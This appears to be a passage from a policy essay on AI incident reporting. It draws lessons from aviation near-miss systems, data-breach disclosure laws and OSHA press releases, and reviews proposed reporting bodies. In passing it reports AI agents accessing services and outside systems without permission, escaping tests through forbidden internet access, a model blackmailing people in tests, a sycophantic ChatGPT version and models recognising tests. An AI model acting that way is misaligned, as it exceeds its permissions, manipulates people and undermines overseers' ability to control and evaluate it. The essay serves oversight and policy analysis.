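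The wing case can be traced from a report to a correction, but it doesn't show how many accidents the reporting system has prevented. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, put the risk on US commercial flights at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. The system's contribution to that figure is hard to isolate because engines, navigation and pilot training also improved while it was running, and no part of the country went without it for comparison. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* describes how the government asked pilots in 2025 how effective they thought the system was, but their opinions can't establish how many accidents it prevented.

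Aviation gets much fuller reporting than hospitals, at least for some events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Bird strikes are hard to overlook, and at least ten other systems supplement the central one. Victims, cloud companies and outside testers could similarly add to what AI developers report about themselves.

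Wei and Heim examined nine American industries and concluded that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. Illinois combines the two purposes by sending every AI incident report to the official who can sue over it. A confidential channel for engineers at AI companies, run by a body that cannot punish them, would be closer to the NASA model and could exist alongside the mandatory reports.

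### What near misses predict

Systems like NASA's collect reports of near misses in the hope of preventing accidents. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on hospital reporting, describes the two assumptions behind this approach, which are that many near misses usually precede a major accident and that near misses and accidents have the same causes.

Safety manuals often express the first assumption as a ratio. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Nobody can check this ratio because the records behind it are lost, yet people still quote it as if it applied everywhere. Such a ratio also depends on how willing people are to report. If a company persuades its staff to report twice as many near misses, its ratio doubles even though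 its work is as dangerous as before.

Readers can also wrongly infer from the ratio that removing near misses removes accidents in proportion. Suppose an AI developer logs 300 near misses in a year. In 290, an agent opened the wrong public web form, and in the other ten, an agent obtained passwords to somebody else's system. The developer could eliminate all the web-form errors and announce a 97% fall in near misses without reducing the risk of a serious break-in. BP made a similar mistake at its Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. It had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety, although slips and falls have different causes from explosions.

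A near miss is a useful warning when it has the same mechanism as the accident people fear, and one such warning is more useful than hundreds of reports about web forms. For example, on July 5, 2026, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service without permission, and within days agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

Organisations do not always recognise which near misses matter. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but changed after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk (The Daily Universe, *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). Airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused crashes before, but not to aircraft that rolled on the runway when they should have been stationary (Claims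 Journal, *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses*, 2016).

Madsen believes that airlines watch near misses more closely than any other industry. If even airlines overlook the kinds of near miss that have not yet caused an accident, AI developers may overlook more, since they have had few accidents to learn from. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses.

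### What data-breach laws achieved

American states adopted laws at different times requiring companies to tell people when their personal information has been lost or stolen, so researchers can compare states with and without these laws. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission in each state before and after its law, using data from 2002 to 2009. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes over time. They estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches at companies accounted for at most 35% of known identity thefts, so this is about 2% of the total.

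Even this modest result is uncertain. An earlier version of the study found no statistically significant effect, as HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) reported. The researchers also had to rely on victims' complaints, and a notice might prompt more victims to complain, which would hide some of the laws' benefit.

Breach disclosure laws force companies to reveal breaches they would otherwise have kept quiet, so Romanosky and colleagues did not judge the laws by the number of reported breaches. AI incident reports have the same problem. If California receives twice as many in 2027 as in 2026, we could not tell from the total alone whether models are behaving worse or companies are reporting more. Measuring the effect on harm requires a count that does not depend on the reports, like the inspector general's count in hospitals.

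The details of a breach law seem to matter a good deal. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* summarises research by Aniket Kesari of New York University, who compared provisions of these laws. The basic duty to disclose had a small effect, while a duty to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches increased reports of identity theft by 4%, perhaps because people who receive many pointless notices stop reading them. The AI laws already send reports to state agencies, and Kesari's results support this approach. His finding on low-risk breaches is weaker evidence against sending near misses to a regulator, because trained officials can sort through many reports more easily than consumers can.

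Supporters of disclosure also expect customers to punish careless companies. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this with the American home improvement chain Home Depot. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that criminals had been stealing customers' card details there, and the company later put the total at 56 million cards. The study compared sales over 20 weeks at 188 stores within three miles of a branch of Lowe's, a rival chain, and 114 stores farther away. If angry customers had switched, sales would have fallen further at the stores near a Lowe's, but the estimated difference was approximately zero.

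The sales estimate, with a standard error of 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about 16%. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss customers who cut their spending equally at both groups of stores. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of another retailer, where customers of the breached part of the business did spend less, although the effect faded. Fear of losing customers may therefore be too weak to make companies careful, even if disclosure helps people protect themselves.

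### When publicity changed other companies' conduct

Publicity had a much larger effect in workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. A workplace with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, but under the $40,000 cutoff only the first got a press release. Comparing what happened near each kind of workplace helps isolate the effect of publicity.

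In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) found that OSHA's press releases led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. In a draft of the study, Johnson (2017) reported 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometres of the one named in the press release.

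The draft also found that workplaces improved in areas with strong unions but not in areas with weak ones, which suggests that employers responded because they feared what workers might demand after reading the news. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but they are hard to replace and can move to a rival company, so they may have similar influence.

The state AI laws cannot produce this effect, because they keep incident reports confidential and the yearly summaries anonymous. States have a good reason not to copy OSHA completely. OSHA publicised violations that its inspectors had found, whereas a state that named every company reporting its own incident would punish companies for being candid. A state could instead name companies that conceal an incident or break their own safety framework, and keep prompt reports confidential.

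### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Ortega groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research because all four can pose extreme risks to national security, and draws on practices from the other three to propose incident reporting for AI.

The main objection to this comparison is that aircraft stay in service for decades, while developers replace their AI models within months. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 three months apart. A fault in one aircraft is likely to exist in others that share the same type of part, and mechanics can look for it there. But a report about one model's peculiarities may reach other developers after that model has gone out of use, especially if they have to wait for a state's yearly summary.

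Correcting one model may also fail to protect people from the next model, and the correction is harder to check than a repair to an aircraft. A mechanic can inspect a new valve, but a developer that has retrained a model has to rely largely on tests, which the model may recognise as tests.

But many faults lie in how developers train and contain their models, and these practices change more slowly than the models do. Models from several companies behaved the same way in the blackmail test, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic later got out of tests through internet access they were not supposed to have. Closing such a connection protects outsiders from the next model as well as the current one.

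How long a lesson stays useful therefore depends on its subject. A prompt that makes one model misbehave may have no effect on its successor, while a rule to keep logs where agents cannot alter them could be useful for years. Other developers would learn most from incident reports that described the test environment, the agent's permissions and the monitoring that failed. A developer could share these details without revealing how it trained the model. The state laws require a short statement, which need not include any of them.

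### The institutions proposed for AI

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures, as investigation boards already do in transport. The agency would work alongside a reporting system that combines mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents, and would extend them to serious near misses.

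The United States still had no such board at the end of 2026. The METR and Redwood investigators needed OpenAI's invitation. California's attorney general can compel evidence but looks for violations of the law. A board with a legal right to evidence could investigate what other developers should learn. It would not always find a clear answer, since Anthropic's researchers could not fully explain why Claude blackmailed people in tests.

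An agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already allows developers to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies involved. The Hugging Face breach might fit the third category, but a model's threat against one employee would be difficult to fit into any of them.

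Sharing information has a clear benefit in principle. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a developer could revise its own safety thresholds after learning of a new risk from a rival. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, also calls for timely notice to the people who can act on it. But the Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that it was unclear how companies used the information-sharing agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has prevented any incidents.

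Two large public databases of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, rely mainly on media reports that the public submits. Dixon and Frase report that the first had 547 separate incidents by September 2023, and that the two are hard to compare because they classify harm differently. Wei and Heim find that such databases often lack the information people need to learn from a failure. They point to a database of dam incidents as a better model because it draws on federal programmes, dam engineers and professional organisations.

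An official AI database could publish developers' reports without names, as NASA does with pilots' reports. Anonymity would be harder to protect because there are so few frontier developers, but a description of a faulty test server need not reveal who owned it.

Gomez and colleagues devised eight criteria for identifying incidents that may need a response from several countries. Their framework would escalate certain events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control, before any harm occurred. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that a single case of smallpox requires notification. The framework also groups small incidents with the same cause, as EU rules for financial companies do.

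The framework is still only a proposal, but the researchers have tried its criteria on ten AI incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two qualified for a lesser alert, and three were excluded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The framework worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part. It worked less well for gradual harms, such as psychological damage from long use of chatbots, because there is no single event to report. For these, the researchers suggest a trigger based on an abnormal change in the rate of harm. They chose the ten cases and applied the criteria themselves, so the exercise shows where the criteria are hard to use but not how often they would classify incidents correctly.

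### Whether AI incident reports have led to corrections

Developers have documented corrections to their own systems. xAI changed Grok's instructions after its outbursts, OpenAI withdrew the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and Anthropic revised its safety training after the blackmail tests. Even without a reporting law, all three had strong reasons to act because the public already knew about the behaviour.

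There is much less evidence that one company's report leads another company to correct a fault. In the closest case, Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and discovered its own break-ins. But OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary, and it prompted a search rather than the repair of a specific fault that OpenAI had described. The public accounts of the 2026 incidents do not show a second developer making such a repair, though it could have happened privately.

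The breach has had some effect on the rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in November the state recommended wider incident reporting. The legislature has not yet acted.

California's first yearly summary is due in January 2027, but a count of reports will not show whether the law has reduced harm. Researchers also cannot repeat the comparison between states that Romanosky and colleagues made. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most will be subject to all three state laws, so there will be no similar group without a reporting duty to compare them with. It would be better for independent auditors to read a random sample of developers' test records every year. They could count unauthorised actions, see how many the developers had reported, and check whether faults from earlier reports had recurred.
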